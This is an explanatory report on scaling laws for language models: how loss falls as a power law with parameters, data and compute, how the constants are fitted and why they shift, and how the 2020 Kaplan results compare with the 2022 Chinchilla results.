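# Scaling laws for language models: the stable power-law form and the changing fitted constants

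## What a scaling law says and which parts of it are fitted

A scaling law for language models is a formula that predicts how well a model will predict text, given the model's size, the amount of text it is trained on and the computation used to train it. Developers mainly use scaling laws to forecast the performance of large models, which are too expensive to train twice. They train small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to estimate how a larger model should perform. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 expressed the trend as a power law, a type of formula explained below. The numbers inside the formula, called constants, have been much less stable than its shape. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that scaling laws are "decided by god" while the constants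 are "determined by members of the technical staff".

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that made scaling laws widely known, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and web text that averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

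Researchers score a prediction by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If the model has read "I really like" and gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.69. The score is 2.30 at a probability of 0.1, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero at 1. The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, is the average of these scores over a long text that the model did not see in training. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

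Some laboratories publish perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of 7.4, or the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. The two measures carry the same information, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using either one to compare developers' models. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

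The formula uses three quantities. N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens. C is training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. N and D nearly determine C. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2N operations in total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This estimate omits some operations whose number grows with the length of text the model reads at once, so it is too low for models with very long inputs.

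### The power law and its floor

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. The simplest version for loss is

L = K / C^f

where K is the coefficient and f is the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to model size and got an exponent of 0.076. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, and it does so whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Each further 5% costs twice as many parameters as the last.

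Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log K − f log C

which is the equation of a straight line. On a graph where both axes are logarithmic, so that each step along an axis is a multiplication, the exponent sets how steeply the line falls and the coefficient sets how high it lies. The straight line is what made the early results so striking, since anyone with a ruler can extend it.

It cannot go on for ever. Text is partly unpredictable: many words could follow "I really like", and no model, however good, can know which one the writer chose. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off in their data but wrote that the trends must eventually flatten for this reason. Later the same year Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant to the power law. With compute as the variable, the formula becomes

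L = E + K / C^f

E is the irreducible loss, the value that the curve approaches but never reaches. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss, which follows the power law. Henighan and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of the data, meaning its built-in unpredictability, and the reducible loss as the extra nats that result from the model's probabilities differing from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly, which nobody can check directly.

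On logarithmic axes, the floor E bends the line. The reducible loss, L − E, still shrinks by the same factor at every equal step along the horizontal axis, but it makes up less and less of the total loss L, so the total falls by a smaller and smaller fraction. The slope at any point is −f × (L − E)/L, where f is the exponent. Subtracting the correct floor makes the line straight again. If the floor is wrong, some curvature remains, and a fitting program will partly compensate for it by changing the exponent.

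### Five claims under one name

People use "the scaling law" for at least five different statements:

1. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, data and compute grow.
2. The reducible part of the loss falls as a power law.
3. The exponents have certain values, such as 0.05 or 0.15.
4. Developers should divide a given amount of compute between parameters and tokens in a certain proportion.
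5. The coefficients and the floor have certain values.

These can fail separately. Loss could fall smoothly without following a power law, or it could follow a power law in every dataset but with a different exponent in each. The advice on dividing compute needs a formula that treats N and D separately. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives one such formula. The advice can change even when the loss at the best division hardly changes.

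Of the fitted constants, the coefficients are the least likely to be facts about language. Suppose an engineer switches to a vocabulary of longer tokens, so that each token carries 10% more text and the loss per token rises by about 10%. K and E rise by the same proportion and f doesn't change, but the models are no worse than before. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that their coefficients depend on the vocabulary and have no "fundamental meaning". The exponent is a better candidate for a lasting number because the change of units doesn't affect it, though this isn't evidence that it stays the same when the data or the training method changes. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses from 485 published models and fitted the formula in N and D separately to different model families. All five of its constants, including the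 exponents, often differed dramatically between families.

The floor is unusual because in principle it measures something real. Henighan and colleagues estimated it twice for several kinds of data, once from the trend with model size and once from the trend with compute. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the two estimates were nearly equal, at 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token. For mathematical problems they differed by a factor of two, at 0.28 and 0.14. The fit for language had no floor, and even the largest models of the day did not allow a meaningful estimate of one. Floors for text are still extrapolations. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte (a unit that does not depend on the vocabulary), while the best model measured under the same settings, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638.

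### A toy example

The table starts from a training method with a reducible loss of 1.0 nat at some amount of compute. It gives the reducible loss at larger amounts for an exponent of 0.15, an exponent of 0.20, and the original exponent of 0.15 with a 10% lower coefficient.

| Compute | f = 0.15 | f = 0.20 | f = 0.15, coefficient 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10× | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
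| 100× | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1,000× | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

A small change in the exponent f greatly changes how much compute is needed to lower the loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the compute when f is 0.15 and 32 times when f is 0.20.

Lowering the coefficient instead makes every entry in the last column nine tenths of the entry in the first, so on logarithmic axes the line moves down without changing slope. The old method needs about twice the compute to match the improved one, and this compute multiplier is the same at every scale. With the steeper exponent, the multiplier grows from 2.2 at 10× to 4.6 at 100× and 10 at 1,000×. A developer who has found a better training method will therefore want to know which kind of improvement it is.

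Telling a lower line from a steeper one takes runs at several well-separated scales; a single comparison is not enough. At ten times the starting compute, the two lines differ by about 0.006 nats, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random numbers at the start of training moves the loss by around 0.02.

The same toy numbers show why exponents from different studies should be compared with care. Adding a floor of 1.7 nats to the first column gives total losses of 2.70, 2.41 and 2.20 over the first hundredfold increase in compute. From the same runs, someone who ignores the floor and fits a straight line through the totals will report an exponent of about 0.04, while someone who subtracts the floor first will report 0.15.

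### How researchers estimate the constants

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, divide the work of fitting and using a scaling law into four stages. Researchers first choose a recipe, meaning the model design, data and training settings at each size. They then train models across a range of sizes and measure each one's loss. Next, a computer searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Finally, the researchers extrapolate by putting a much larger C into the fitted formula to predict the loss. Ideally, someone then trains the large model to check the prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to results from over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters, then trained a 70-billion-parameter model to test the resulting recommendation.

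Most studies are far smaller. In the survey by Li and colleagues, most papers that reported how many data points they used had fitted their law to fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 had trained any model above 2 billion parameters. Most reported no meaningful check of their fit. The survey also found no agreement on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a law can be trusted.

If the floor were known, the search would be as easy as subtracting it, taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, though Li and colleagues warn that taking logarithms also distorts the errors and gives too much weight to those at small values. Even with a known floor, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that errors at the ends of the fitted range affect the forecast most, because they tilt the line. Suppose there are five runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and the forecast is for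 a hundred times the compute of the largest. A 1% error in the middle run moves the forecast by 0.2%, while the same error in the largest run moves it by 1%. The noise can be larger than that, since Choshen and colleagues put the difference in loss between otherwise identical models at up to 4%.

In practice the floor is unknown, so the program has to find E, K and f together. This is difficult because a lower floor with a shallower slope looks much like a higher floor with a steeper one. Suppose the toy method, with its floor of 1.7, coefficient of 1.0 and exponent of 0.15, has a rival with a floor of 1.5, a coefficient of 1.2 and an exponent of 0.117. Over the first hundredfold of compute, the original gives losses of 2.70, 2.41 and 2.20, and the rival gives 2.70, 2.42 and 2.20, which are too close for any ordinary experiment to separate. With a thousand times more compute than the last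 of those points, the original predicts 1.88 and the rival 1.81. The original needs about five times as much compute as the rival to reach a loss of 1.88, and more than twenty times as much to reach 1.81. A loss of 1.6 is reachable with enough compute under the rival, but impossible under the original because it is below the floor of 1.7.

On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two sets of constants whose fitting error was within 1% of the best possible, yet at 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four collections of real runs from earlier studies, they looked for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the usual search procedure, and the estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the spread on real data arose because the usual search had missed the best fit by 2% to 180%.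 A better search would narrow that spread, but the artificial case suggests that some would remain.

A law can also predict well with constants that are wrong for the models it is applied to. Choshen and colleagues took the two constants for model size from one family of models, applied them to other families and fitted only the remaining constants. For the OLMo models, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from a single 1-billion-parameter model. For the OPT models, their prediction from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion was off by 25%. A good forecast is therefore weak evidence that any one of the constants is right, particularly when the extrapolation is short. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends keeping some larger runs out of the fit to test the formula on, and checking the leftover errors for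 a pattern. Both are good advice, but the runs that would best test a forecast cost the most to train.

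## 2017 to 2020: the first power laws and their first constants

### Learning curves before 2020

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each subset. They then plotted the error of these best models against the amount of data. The experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time.

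All four fields showed a power law. Models trained on very little data did no better than guessing, and the researchers expected every curve to flatten eventually, though none of their real tasks had reached that point. The measured exponents differed between fields and were much smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that theorists had mostly predicted.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 to 0.070 |
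| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 |
| Translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.296 to 0.299 |
| Image classification | Share of images wrong | 0.309 |
| Image classification | Loss | 0.350 |

Within a field, better methods lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two different network designs for predicting words had nearly the same exponent. For predicting characters, switching to Adam, a method for adjusting the parameters during training, lowered the loss by about 5% but changed the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they "have yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent". In terms of the toy example above, every improvement they tried changed the coefficient.

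The evidence for this was fairly narrow. Both word-prediction designs were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, and the comparison covered only two training methods. When the errors of large models drifted above the line, the researchers attributed this to poor tuning and tuned the models further. This was sensible engineering, but it made a straight-line fit more likely. The exponent also depended on the measure of error. For the image models, it was 0.309 for how often the top guess was wrong and 0.488 for how often the right answer was missing from the top five.

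Hestness and colleagues treated model size as something to adjust to the data. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put both quantities into one formula. In the notation used here, its core is

error = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where A and B are coefficients, α and β are exponents and E is a floor. An extra factor covers models that are still guessing. The researchers fitted the formula to six image datasets and three text datasets. From models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, they predicted the errors of larger runs on ImageNet, a standard image collection, and WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, with average relative errors under 5%. The largest text dataset had only 100 million words, however, and the largest language model 41 million parameters.

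### The 2020 experiments

Kaplan and colleagues studied Transformers, the network design that GPT-2 and its successors use, over a far wider range. Their training text, WebText2, came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. It held 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion.

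These parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. In small models, the embeddings contain most of the parameters. A two-layer model with lists of 128 numbers has about 6.6 million parameters in its embeddings and 0.4 million elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings because models of different depths fell on a single curve without them.

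Most runs used the same schedule of 250,000 parameter updates with 524,288 tokens per update, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the dataset. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose for the first 3,000 updates and then fell gradually to zero. The authors tried other schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

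They reported three laws. Each describes the loss when one quantity is scarce and the others are plentiful.

| Scarce quantity | Fitted law for the loss | Loss multiplied by, after doubling | After a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Data | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Compute | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Here C is measured in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each), and D is the size of the dataset. A model could read the dataset several times, and training stopped once the test loss no longer fell. The numerators, which the paper calls N_c, D_c and C_c, determine the coefficient K: each one raised to its law's exponent equals K. For example, the law for parameters can be written as L = 11.5 / N^0.076.

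Kaplan and colleagues had to adjust the compute law because the most efficient batch size (the number of tokens per update) changes as the loss falls, and most runs had used a single size. The unadjusted runs gave an exponent of 0.057. When they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches, the exponent became 0.050. They also derived the exponent from their formula for training curves and got 0.054 in the main text and 0.052 in an appendix. These small differences matter because halving the loss takes about a million times the compute at 0.050 and about 190,000 times at 0.057.

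The power laws fitted visibly better than alternatives such as logarithms. The evidence spanned eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in parameters, but only a little over two in data.

### One formula for model size and data

Kaplan and colleagues combined the laws for parameters and data into a joint formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^(α_D)

where α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data. They chose its shape on three principles. A change of vocabulary should be able to rescale the whole loss. With unlimited data the formula should reduce to the law for parameters, and with unlimited parameters to the law for data. Finally, when data is plentiful, the penalty for having a finite amount should shrink in proportion to 1/D, as errors due to random variation in a sample often do. This last principle is why N and D enter the formula differently. The authors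 called it speculative and said that the good fit was the better justification.

For a model with a billion parameters, the fitted formula gives a loss of 2.32 with unlimited data and 2.37 with 22 billion tokens. To keep the penalty for limited data constant as the parameter count N grows, data must grow as N^0.74, so a model eight times larger needs about five times the data.

The formula puts no floor under the loss. If N and D both grow without limit, both terms in the brackets shrink to zero, and so does the predicted loss, which the authors knew was impossible. The joint formula had to reduce to the two single-quantity laws, and neither of them had a floor, so it could not have one either.

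Other researchers mostly did not adopt the form of Kaplan's formula. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, point out that in some settings theory predicts fractional powers of D instead of 1/D. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares Kaplan's formula with the 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which has the same three terms as the core of Rosenfeld's. It fits both formulas to runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and tests them at other ratios. On average, Kaplan's formula explained 50% of the variation in loss and the 2022 formula explained 78%. Part of the gap came from fits in which the search never moved the coefficients from their starting values, so the comparison somewhat overstates the weakness of Kaplan's form.

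### Larger models, little more data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. To find the best balance, Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula to the training curves:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

where S is the number of updates, adjusted for batch size. At fixed compute, a larger model gets fewer updates, so the first term falls and the second rises. The loss is lowest when the second term is about a tenth of the first. Developers should therefore stop training while the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Compared with training to within 2% of that level, the authors calculated, this reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters and 65% less compute.

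The best model size in their runs grew with compute as C^0.73, close to the exponent of 0.71 they derived from the formula. That leaves data growing as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about five times larger and trained on only about twice as much text. Their fitted constants give the following allocations.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
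|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 |
| 10 | 7 billion | 37 billion | 5.3 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 billion | 130 billion | 0.6 |

At any one level of compute, the exact model size matters little. Kaplan et al. (2020) estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. However, the effect of an error in the allocation exponent grows with scale. If the exponent is too high by 0.1, then after a thousandfold increase in compute the recommended model is twice as large as it should be. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, later attributed much of Kaplan et al.'s exponent of 0.73 to leaving embedding parameters out of the count in small models.

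OpenAI acted on the advice within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, cites the analysis as its reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". The largest version had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Under Kaplan's constants, the same compute would have trained a model with roughly 300 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, so GPT-3 followed the advice only partway.

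GPT-3 also tested the forecast, and the power law for compute continued for two more orders of magnitude with little or no deviation. This is much stronger evidence for the smooth decline in loss than for the allocation of compute, because all eight main GPT-3 models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The runs could not show whether a smaller model trained on more text would have done better than the largest one.

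### Which findings the authors expected to last

Kaplan and colleagues compared their relations to the ideal gas law, which links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas regardless of the details of its molecules. But they tied the fitted values to WebText2 and said that the coefficients N_c, D_c and C_c depend on the vocabulary. These coefficients vary strongly with the vocabulary because the exponents are so small. If longer tokens raise the loss per token by 10%, N_c has to grow by a factor of 3.5 and C_c by a factor of nearly 7.

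The exponents seemed more stable. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also tested its models on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a general collection of web pages. The loss on each fell with nearly the same exponent as the loss on WebText2, and the gap was small and grew slowly. This showed that the exponent did not depend much on the test text, but all the models had trained on WebText2, so the experiment could not show whether different training text would change it.

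The shape of the network also had little effect on the loss. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent.

Even within the paper, the exponent for data was 0.095 when the authors fitted data alone and 0.103 when they fitted the joint formula, while D_c fell from 5.4 × 10¹³ to 1.8 × 10¹³. They described the differences as very slight, which is fair for the exponent. But D_c changed threefold, which shows how far a coefficient can move to compensate for a small change in an exponent.

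Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, which made it hard to know when the laws could be trusted. The fits were poor for the smallest dataset, where one pass through the text took only 40 updates. They had not tried higher learning rates for short runs, which might have helped, and they might have failed to tune some other setting that affects scaling.

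### Where the laws contradict each other

The paper also shows that its own laws cannot all hold indefinitely. Under the recommended allocation, the amount of text grows only as about C^0.26. Under the data law, the lowest loss achievable with that much text falls as roughly C^(−0.03), but under the compute law, loss falls faster, as C^(−0.050). On logarithmic axes these are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

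Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The laws would have to break down at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that models at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats per token a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

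GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop-days, a third of the compute at the estimated crossing. A more modest explanation for the contradiction was that the paper's split of compute between model size and data was wrong. If data grew as about C^0.53 instead of C^0.27, the two lines would be parallel and never cross. The paper's rule for avoiding overfitting, D ∝ N^0.74, gives nearly the same exponent, since data must grow as C^0.54 if model size grows as C^0.73. The contradiction was an early sign that 0.27 might be too low, though the paper did not draw that conclusion.

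Henighan and colleagues found the same kind of crossing in models of small images. A 5% change in the allocation exponent moved the crossing point a long way. They suggested that larger models learn more from each token until they reach the limit set by the data, and that the compute curve would then bend to follow the data curve. If so, they wrote, the best balance between model size and data might eventually change.

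### Other kinds of data, and a floor

Henighan and colleagues trained Transformers on images, video, pictures paired with captions, and mathematical problems. In most cases, a power law with a floor fitted the loss. Low-resolution images were the most demanding test because the models came so close to the floor that the reducible loss, the part above the floor, became very small. It still followed a power law. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the trend with data gave a floor of 599 nats per image, close to the floors from the trends with model size and compute (602 for compute).

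Interpreting the floor as the entropy of the data worked less well for mathematics. Each question in the dataset had one correct answer, so the entropy of the answers should have been zero, but both fitted floors were above zero. A fitted floor can therefore include limits of the models or the training as well as unpredictability in the data.

The exponents for compute varied widely. Video had an exponent of 0.14 and mathematics 0.17, while images had 0.19 at 8 by 8 pixels, 0.16 at 16 by 16 and 0.10 at 32 by 32. The images were the same photographs at different resolutions, so the exponent depended on how the researchers presented the data as well as on its subject.

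The allocation exponent varied much less, ranging from 0.64 to 0.75 across domains. Henighan and colleagues had not expected this and described the trend as nearly universal. They concluded that data should grow only as about N^0.4, which supported the earlier advice to spend most new compute on larger models. The agreement was weaker confirmation than it looked, because all the experiments counted parameters without embeddings and read the best model size from the lower edge of the training curves. An error due to this shared method could have appeared in every domain.

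For language, the paper uses results from the GPT-3 runs and gives exponents of 0.070 for parameters and 0.048 for compute, slightly below the earlier 0.076 and 0.050. These come from fits without a floor, so they are not comparable with the exponents for images and video. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor cut the exponent for model size nearly in half in a fit to six published language models from the Pythia family. They expect the 0.070 is too low for the same reason. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), one set of training runs gives a compute exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one.

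## 2022: Chinchilla changes the balance between model size and data

By early 2022, developers had built several language models larger than GPT-3 without training them on more text. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that these models were much too large for the compute used to train them. They recommended increasing model size and training text by the same factor, about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute, whereas the 2020 advice had been to use most additional compute for larger models. Researchers often call these results the Chinchilla scaling laws, after the model that DeepMind trained to test them.

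### The 2022 experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 Transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The text came from MassiveText, a DeepMind collection of web pages, books, news articles and code, and no run used all of it. Most of the models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues included embeddings in their parameter counts.

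The researchers also matched each run's learning-rate schedule to its length, whereas most of the 2020 runs had shared one long schedule. The learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run. When the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run, the final loss was clearly worse because the learning rate had not fallen far enough. The loss measured partway through a long run is therefore higher than a shorter run could reach on the same number of tokens, so researchers have to train a model twice to learn how well it does on 10 billion tokens and on 100 billion.

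### Three ways to find the best model size

One method used whole training curves. The researchers trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. They smoothed the curves of loss against compute. At each of 1,500 compute values, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. They then fitted power laws to these lowest points, called the envelope of the curves, to estimate how the best model size and number of tokens grow with compute. The allocation exponent *a*, the power of compute with which the best model size grows, was 0.50.

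For the isoFLOP method, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving each one as many tokens as the budget allowed. The final losses, plotted against the logarithm of model size, form a valley, with models that are too small on the left and models that have seen too little text on the right. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted a power law relating best size to compute, which gave an exponent of 0.49. Many laboratories have since adopted the method, although *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the parabola's lowest point can differ slightly from the true best size.

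The formula fit used the final losses of all these runs at once. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

and searched for the five constants that brought the formula closest to the data. They compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses with the Huber loss, a measure of error that gives outliers less weight than squaring does. Because such a search can get stuck, they started it from 4,500 different points and kept the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe this procedure as widely used. The allocation exponent from the formula was 0.46.

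The table compares the methods. The ranges come from refitting each law to random samples of the data. The last four columns give the best number of tokens per parameter for four model sizes.

| Method | Exponent *a* | Range | 1 billion | 10 billion | 175 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| IsoFLOP | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 |
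| Formula fit | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 27 | 41 | 69 | 94 |

All three exponents are far from the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported. The three methods imply that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on at least 3.7 trillion tokens, over 12 times as many as GPT-3 was. But the methods share a training setup and many of the same runs, so they don't independently confirm each other. The formula fit also gives different results for large models than the other two methods, and its uncertainty range is suspiciously narrow. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues traced both problems to errors in the fit.

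### The formula and the best allocation

Besides the floor E, the formula has a size term and a data term. The size term, A / N^α, is the loss added because a model with N parameters cannot represent the ideal probabilities exactly. The data term, B / D^β, is the further loss from training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of updates. Any model's loss can be split into a floor and two such parts, but the formula also assumes that the size term depends only on N and the data term only on D, each through a power law. Theoretical results for simpler cases had suggested exponents of about 0.5.

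The fitted exponents were lower, at 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. Besiroglu and colleagues give the exponents before rounding as 0.339 and 0.285, and the calculations below use those values.

A short calculation turns the formula into advice. With a fixed amount of compute C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes the number of tokens at D = C / (6N). The loss then depends on N alone:

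L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

At the best model size, a small change in N makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives the condition

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by about α per cent. At fixed compute it also takes away 1% of the tokens, which raises the data term by about β per cent. The condition says that at the best size the gain and the loss cancel. Solving it for N and D gives

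N = G × (C / 6)^a and D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(1 − a)

where a = β / (α + β) and G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α + β)). A larger β means a larger *a*. If loss falls quickly with data, a modest amount of extra text is enough, and more of the new compute can go into parameters.

Putting these values back into the formula shows how the loss falls when every model has the best size. Both N^α and D^β grow as C raised to the power αβ / (α + β), so the size term and the data term shrink at the same rate, and

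L = E + K / C^f, with f = αβ / (α + β)

This is the power law with a floor from the start of the report, derived from the laws for parameters and data. The fitted exponents give *a* = 0.46 and f = 0.155.

The allocation exponent *a* depends only on the ratio of β to α, while f also depends on how large they are. If α and β are both 0.3, *a* is 0.5 and f is 0.15. If they are both 0.5, *a* is still 0.5 but f is 0.25. An experiment that determines how to divide compute between model size and data therefore may not determine how fast the loss will fall.

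The exponent of 0.155 is about three times the 2020 compute exponent of 0.050, mostly because the 2022 formula subtracts a floor from the loss and the 2020 fit did not. Under the 2022 formula, the slope of the total loss is 0.065 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 0.052 at 10²⁰ and 0.041 at 10²¹. These slopes only roughly match the 2020 exponent because the training text and vocabulary were different.

Hoffmann and colleagues kept the power laws in N and D but replaced Kaplan's joint formula with a sum that, like Rosenfeld's, includes a floor. This also removes the crossing between the 2020 laws for compute and data, because in the additive formula the loss for a given amount of text is never below E + B / D^β, and under the best allocation the data term shrinks as fast as the rest of the reducible loss.

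### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

Dividing the best D by the best N gives the token ratio:

D / N = (1 / G²) × (C / 6)^((α − β)/(α + β))

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, derive the same relation. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is independent of compute only if α equals β. If α is larger, the loss falls faster with model size than with data, so the data term becomes harder to reduce and the best ratio rises with compute. With the 2022 exponents, it rises by about 22% for every tenfold increase in compute. This is why the last row of the table rises from 27 to 94, while the envelope row, with an exponent of almost exactly 0.5, stays near 20.

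The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the envelope and isoFLOP results and from the Chinchilla model itself, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. A constant ratio requires equal exponents, and its value of 20 also depends on the coefficients A and B. If B doubled and everything else stayed the same, the best ratio would be about nine times higher. The rule is therefore more sensitive to changes in data and training method than the advice to increase model size and data together.

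Chinchilla's best ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter is not very sensitive to how researchers count parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the sizes Hoffmann and colleagues listed for 50 models differ from those given by a standard formula by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. They refit the law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. Multiplying every count by the same factor mostly changes the coefficient A. Adding the same number of parameters to every model has a larger effect because it changes small models by a larger percentage than big ones, which changes the exponent α and makes the best ratio drift with compute.

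### Chinchilla against Gopher

Training Gopher had taken about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. For this compute budget, the three methods gave an optimal model size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end, partly because it needed less text, and trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

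| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | 7.16 | 7.75 |
| The Pile, web pages, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.667 | 0.691 |
| The Pile, older books, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.656 |
| MMLU, correct answers | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, average score | 65.1% | 54.4% |

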